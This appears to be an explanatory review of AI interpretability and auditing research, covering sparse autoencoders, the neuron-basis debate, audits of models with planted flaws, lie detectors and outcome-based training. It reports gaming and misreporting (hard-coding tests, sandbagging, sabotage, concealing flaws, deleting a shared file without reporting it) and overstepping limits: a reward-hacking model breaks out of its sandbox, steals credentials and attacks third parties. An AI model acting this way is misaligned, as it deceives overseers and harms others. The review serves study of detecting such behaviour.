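Méloux and colleagues (December 2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. The counterpart of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They point to reports that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of such networks. The saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised the weights were an early case. The problem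 is particularly awkward for sparse autoencoders, because common overall scores often fail to separate features that a model learned from features that would have appeared anyway. A random network may pass on much of the structure already in its input, so the autoencoder may find regularities in English that researchers then attribute to the model.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with some uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. Suppose a probe for false statements is right 80% of the time on a trained model. If probes on random versions of the model are right 72% of the time, training accounts for only eight percentage points of that accuracy. A researcher who tries 99 random versions and finds that none reaches 80% can report a p-value of 1/(99 + 1), or 0.01. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether the data can identify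 a single explanation, since two different accounts of a network's workings may fit every measurement equally well.

Beating a random network is a weak test, because an explanation can reflect something the model learned and still misdescribe it. A harder test would compare the explanation with a rival that predicts the same activations but a different result when someone patches them.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

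Another way to test a tool is to check whether a simpler method does the same task as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 labelled text datasets to compare probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on the raw activations. They tested conditions in which a good list of concepts should help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed test data. The probes built on autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the collection's performance.

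*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting and steering concepts in two open-weight models. Instructions in the prompt steered the models better than any method that altered their internals. Methods as simple as taking the difference between two averages detected concepts best, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders gave two replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong features, because a feature that activates on texts about a concept may have little influence on what the model writes next. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave the other reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders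 to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An ordinary probe, unlike a sparse autoencoder, needs labelled examples of what it looks for, so it cannot be trained to find a fault that nobody has thought of.

The second reply matters more for inspection before release, where unknown faults are the main worry. It also requires less accuracy from the tool. An autoencoder whose labels point to 50 possible faults, two of them real, could be very useful to someone with time to test all 50, though the labels alone would be poor evidence of a fault.

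In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features, which raises the question of whether researchers need the autoencoder. They also traced circuits directly between neurons, which avoids any error from an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction.

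### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who first described superposition, announced that they had misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, returns to InceptionV1 and argues that its cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). Another circuit had seemed to store a car among unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. The network's last layer had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

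Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. The improvement comes from both better tools and newer models.

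The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two. The figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor tries to explain. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and included a number only because early readers felt lost without one.

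*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports tests that depend less on such judgments. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The judge's test was easy, though, because a description that was right about the topic but wrong about the details could be enough to rule out random text.

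A 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it sounds. If loss falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a rough value for language models, a 2.9% rise corresponds to training with only 56% of the computing power. By the same formula, Bushnaq's figure for autoencoders, "less than a tenth" of the computing power, corresponds to a rise of at least 12%. The neurons still do much better, although the two figures describe different models and different parts of them.

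inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short pseudonymous post, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose about twentyfold, however, because the largest model has so many more. A person who wants to follow one prediction has to deal with the number, so by this measure bigger models are getting harder to read even as they become sparser.

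Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a conclusion close to Cammarata's by a different route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so it can only push the model in one direction or the exact opposite. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases.

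In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the J-lens, so they would have missed anything it can't detect, which may include things the model represents but has no word for.

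Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream may still be useful.

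Critics mostly objected to how people interpreted the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

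Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't conflict, because they measure different things. Each of the two neurons in the credit network detects a single, clear feature. Neuron A detects many missed payments relative to the length of the credit history, and neuron B detects more than two missed payments. An auditor could label both correctly and still miss the fault, which lies in how the network combines them. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In a model with a million neurons, combinations may be most of what an auditor needs to understand.

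Nanda and seven colleagues had set out a different standard for such work ten months before the essay, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They explained why their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now prefer to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to measure progress by results. By that standard, readable neurons would have little value unless they helped someone do a job better.

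*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons on several such tasks. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. Neurons also helped to explain a failure of "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case about cyberattacks. Developers judge these methods by whether the model then gets test questions wrong. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested lowered the scores but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of outputs alone could miss.

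## Audits of models with planted flaws

Shone and Dunlap could check that their auditor had found the right behaviour because researchers had planted it in the model. Nobody has a list of the faults in an ordinary model, so if auditors report two, the model may have had two or twenty. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) treats this as one of two main problems with audits. The other is how much of researchers' time they take.

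Planting a flaw provides the answer sheet. The procedure has three steps:

1. One team trains a known flaw into a model and confirms that the model now shows it.
2. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is search for it, with set tools and limited time.
3. The auditors report what they think is wrong, and a judge compares their report with the truth.

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can check whether inspectors find it without waiting for a borrower to default. They can also measure how much a tool helps by comparing inspectors who have it with inspectors who don't. Suppose a researcher changes neuron B's outgoing weight in the credit network from 1 to −4, so that a third missed payment makes a long-standing customer look safer. Twenty inspectors can only submit applicants and read the scores, while another twenty can also read the weights. If five of the first group and 15 of the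 second find the fault, reading the weights raised the success rate from 25% to 75%, at least for this fault.

Researchers can have an AI auditor search the same model many times, starting afresh each time, whereas human auditors know the answer after their first search. One of Anthropic's AI auditors uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts when it worked alone, and in 42% when researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Another found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read through the many suspicious conversations it produced.

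### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare tools. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and gave each model one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic.

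The researchers planted each of 14 flaws in two ways. They trained some models on sample conversations in which an assistant showed the flaw, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the flaw, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in all. According to the post announcing *AuditBench*, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before the training against confessing, and about 2% after the stronger version of it.

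The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After each run, it made ten guesses about the flaw, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

Several of the tools only send queries to the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's reply. Each of these tools also had an automated version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results.

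| Extra tool | Runs in which the investigator found the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, by hand | about 35% each |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

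It is generous to count a run as a success if any one of ten guesses is right, because a developer auditing a real model would still have to work out which of the ten to act on. Every AuditBench model also has a planted flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would report a flaw in a model that has none.

Automated text completion's 58.0% success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaws. On models trained on documents, the method succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The four groups of models are equal in size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may well write something similar when asked to continue a document, but a developer can't count on that if the model picked up its flaw by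 accident.

Five of the tools read or alter the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, also depended on the training:

| How the model learned the flaw | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Close to zero |
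| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The last group was the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across the set-ups. Nine of the 12 tools did worse there than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

One reader who commented on the announcement found this surprising. Training the models not to confess changed what they would admit in conversation, but nobody had trained them to resist tools that read their internals, so one might have expected those tools to gain an advantage as the models became more secretive. The reader took the result as a real setback for using such tools in audits. Another agreed but thought it counted mainly against the current tools, since researchers have tried only a small fraction of the possible ways to use a model's internals.

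Some tools worked much better on particular models than their averages suggest. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the flaw in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which had identified features about governing AI. It found the flaw in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with automated text completion. For the model that praised Anthropic's staff, none of the tools that use internals helped, but automated user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the flaw. When asked to write a user's message, the model wrote messages in which people introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the investigator then checked how it treated such users.

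### Why evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by asking another model whether the tool's output contained strong evidence of the flaw. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator.

The clearest example is a model with a flaw in how it writes code. Suppose a user asks for a program that predicts tomorrow's share prices from today's and supplies three test cases. Nobody can write such a program, and a sound model would respond that the task is impossible. The flawed model instead writes code that passes the tests by checking for those three inputs and returning the expected answers. It presents this code as a complete solution, although the code does not work for any other input.

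A sparse autoencoder found features of this model with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knew the flaw would see the connection at once. The investigator, which didn't, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed it. To expose the flaw, it would have had to give the model an impossible problem with some test cases and read the resulting code. The label identified the right subject but not the situation in which the model misbehaves. For AI regulation, the subject was probably enough, because a few questions about particular laws would bring out the model's opinions.

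The same thing happened with evidence from ordinary conversations. One model became more enthusiastic the longer a conversation lasted. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

Tools can also waste the investigator's time. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false confessions. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model directly about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37.

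The investigator sometimes didn't use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used it, which explains much of the difference between the manual and automated versions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to need less of this help. The results for tools that read internals may therefore partly reflect a small model's limited skill at using them, although more skill would also help an investigator that only asks questions.

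### Telling flawed models from sound ones

A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, so some experiments also include models without planted flaws. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded test by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for deliberate underperformance. They classified only one of five models correctly, and then two of five once they could also train the models.

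Auditors did much better when the flaws were not meant to be hard to detect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. Three of the five models sometimes sabotaged the company's work and two did not. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

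The AI auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall scores and reports revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence of the other two was lost when the auditor averaged the scores and summarised the notes, partly because even the sound models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

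### Access, data and computing power

AuditBench compares tools while keeping the investigator's other resources mostly the same. An auditor who cannot see a model's internals might compensate with more queries or more powerful analysis methods. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well this works for three different audits.

In each audit, researchers trained a small neural network, called a detector, to do the auditor's job. They varied the detector's access to the audited model, its number of examples and its number of parameters. At the lowest level of access, the detector received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answers, then the activations, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

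The detector had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 60% of another, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the detector between four and 100 queries at a time.

Access to internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and with a reasonably large detector more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. An auditor who simply compares the approval rates of 50 applicants from each group has a standard error of

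√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.095

which is almost as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 applicants from each group, it falls to about 0.01, and the auditor still has no need to look inside the model.

**Spotting falsified answers.** In the next audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different input. A detector given only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. If a lender replies "approved" when its model refused the applicant, the auditor sees an answer that would be normal for someone else and can't recognise it as false without already knowing what the model would do.

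Seeing the numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers discard. In the credit network, neuron B is on whenever someone has more than two missed payments. If the lender reports that it was off for an applicant with four, an auditor who knows what the neuron does can tell something is wrong. Together, these gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.7, so many falsified answers remained hard to recognise even with full access to the layers. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

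**Detecting lies.** The last audit used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The detector learned from conversations in which the models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the detector's AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, training on 100 conversations gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 conversations without it. With full access and 3,000 conversations, the average AUROC reached 0.99.

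Goyal and colleagues then tested the same detectors on three other kinds of lie, in which a model denied knowing something when the user seemed to have harmful intentions, changed its usual answer under pressure, or misdescribed itself. The average AUROC fell to 0.67. For answers that changed under pressure, the detectors for two of the language models did no better than guessing.

Detectors trained on more conversations generally did slightly worse on other kinds of lie. The lies used in training all followed an instruction to deceive, so the detectors may have partly learned to recognise traces of that instruction in the activations. An auditor who tested a detector only on the kind of lie used to train it would have missed this problem.

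### Flaws that nobody planted

The share of planted flaws that auditors find can be used to estimate how many real ones they missed only if both kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose auditors find 60% of the planted flaws in a model and also 30 that nobody planted. If they find unplanned flaws at the same rate, the model had 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them, and 20 remain. But if they find only 20% of unplanned flaws, the model had 150, and 120 remain. Auditors can't tell from the experiment which estimate is right, because it doesn't measure the rate at which they find unplanned flaws.

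Planted flaws may well be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a small amount of material about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves readable traces in the model's activations. They ran 33 such models on the first few tokens of random web pages and subtracted the original model's activations on the same tokens. The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated material into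 the training mostly removed the traces.

Flaws that arise in ordinary training may leave no such marks, and auditors often have no unflawed version of the model to subtract. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tried to plant flaws more realistically. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could detect a quirk still varied widely with the training method. Activation oracles and steering usually had some of their lowest scores when the researchers worked the quirk into the developer's original training data, the method closest to how a model might pick one up by accident.

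Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the trained ones. Mixing in unrelated material had no consistent effect on the oracles, which conflicts with the earlier finding by Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to detect in two, easier in two and about as hard in four. The models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

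Planting a flaw in a model can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) showed that planting flaws often damages a model's general abilities. Some models repeated themselves or could no longer explain their answers. A tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on a healthy one. Among 19 models with quirks from the same collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women.

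The most direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses that language models gave to real users' prompts, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a line of code produced random numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma model told the user in 26 of 30 attempts that they went up to 9. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

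An AI predictor then had to judge, without running the experiment, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave it activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. All three had helped find planted flaws in earlier studies, but none improved the predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for predictors from three companies.

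Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. A planted flaw often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that is not in the prompt, so an auditor can search for it. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was visible in the prompt. The predictor needed the information that the variable names had caused the error, and the tools' output almost never included such a link. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the output of the tool that writes descriptions included the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

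The experiment covered only tools that read activations, and the predictor was given the behaviour to explain, so it did not test whether such tools can find an unplanned flaw that nobody has noticed. Anyone able to query Gemma could also have found the cause by editing the prompt, for one or two dollars per investigation. Auditors need these tools more for questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Researchers don't have known answers to those questions, so they can't score the tools on them.

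## Training experiments with feedback on results only

Researchers planted most of the flaws studied in those audits. Ordinary training can also produce flaws, for example by rewarding a model only for its results. This usually happens in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely.

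### What a pass mark leaves out

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem in 20 steps and gets each step wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a solution without errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Failed attempts contain 1.2 wrong steps on average, so nearly 19 of the 20 steps are correct. A single fail mark doesn't show which steps are correct, and training on it makes all 20 less likely.

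A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two. Because the final answer, 12, is right, a grader that checks only answers would reward the false statement along with the correct steps.

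### Answers and reasoning in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happens. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on school word problems. Some versions learned only from whether their final answers were right, while others imitated worked solutions written by people. Each version made 96 attempts at a problem, and the researchers picked one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second model trained to score attempts. Human raters then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers.

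| What the model learned from | How the researchers picked an attempt | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
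| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as learning from worked solutions, and it needed much less supervision, because a final answer is a few tokens long and a worked solution is hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. The figures for reasoning are rough, since raters often disagreed. The 19.8% reasoning error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

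The reward models trained on whether final answers were correct agreed with human judgments of the reasoning steps 85% of the time, but with the labels they had learned from 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, for instance when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

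*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model was trained on these labels to estimate the chance that each step was right. Multiplying those chances gave the score for a solution, so 20 steps at 0.98 each would score 0.67. Given many attempts at each of 500 test problems, the model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of them. On about 230 questions from recent exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

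The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the feedback differed. Feedback on steps again produced the better reward model. They think this is because feedback on steps shows where the error is. On hard problems most attempts fail, so marking one more as wrong adds little information. With a 10% error rate per step, for example, 88% of 20-step attempts would contain a mistake. The experiment may also explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers between the two kinds of feedback. A small amount of feedback on steps does about as well as a large amount on answers, and it does better when there is more of it.

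This result strengthens Stuhlmüller and Byun's case for judging steps, because the method they argue is safer also got more answers right. But Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a reward model picks among finished attempts, and they measured only final answers. They didn't use the scores to train the problem-solving model. The people labelling steps had also seen the correct final answers, which would be impossible for a question whose answer won't be known for thirty years.

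A later theoretical result casts doubt on whether feedback on results is inherently worse. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible attempts, learning from results needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as tasks get longer. It suggests that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. However, a polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step problem would need 400 times as much data.

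### Why developers chose checkable results

Leading reasoning models from 2025 on have nevertheless learned largely from results that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in unusual detail. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this work, explains that DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. The model earned rewards for matching the known answer or writing code that ran correctly, and for using the required format.

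R1-Zero learned by a method called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to that one number, whether the token belongs to a good step or a bad one. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is wasteful, but the checking is automatic, so a developer can compensate for the limited feedback by running an enormous number of attempts.

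DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps early in the project and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training learns to get high scores from the judge without reasoning well. The developer also has to keep retraining the judge. For the same reasons, DeepSeek avoided using neural reward models to score R1-Zero's results.

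Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected gaming to come from rewarding results, but DeepSeek ran into it when rewarding steps. Both findings are compatible if gaming depends mainly on how easily a model can fool the grader. A program that compares two numbers is hard to fool, while a neural network that judges an argument has weak spots that a model will probably learn to exploit during a long training run.

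R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company therefore supplemented feedback on results when it trained its main model, R1, so that people could follow the reasoning. It started R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. A later stage also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, this time with neural reward models.

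### What models learn when cheating pays

Checking code is less reliable than checking a numerical answer, because tests cover only some inputs. A model can pass by tailoring its code to the test cases, as one of the AuditBench models did. If the grade depends only on whether the tests pass, training rewards this cheating as much as code that solves the problem.

Developers worry that a model rewarded for cheating may learn something more general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this from training in some of the company's real coding environments. In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues described a larger test in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 production environments they knew to be hackable, to simulate a training run without the company's usual precautions.

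The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's infrastructure after describing that infrastructure as real, although its instructions put everything outside the test off limits. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader seemed to favour it. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

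Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of a motive to preserve itself or sabotage research. This is reassuring, but it makes auditing harder because ordinary alignment tests showed little wrong. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of extra training in general. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for recent real attacks by AI agents, and the comparison supports little more than that.

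Other experiments found milder effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat in particular contexts and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar ones, but didn't become broadly misaligned. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up Anthropic's 2025 work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some misalignment. How far cheating spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, but nobody has worked out which details matter most.

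OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The company notes that versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. As long as the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do the task well get the same marks, so a developer can't tell from results alone which one training has produced.

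### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such case, in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

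| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order at the top of the table is uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show what caused the cheating, because the tracker measures behaviour and the companies trained their models in different ways.

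Rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited each run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions, so the rate of honest solutions was only 26.1%. A developer who rewarded every pass would have rewarded cheating in more than a third of the passing runs. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in four models a prompt against cheating increased it.

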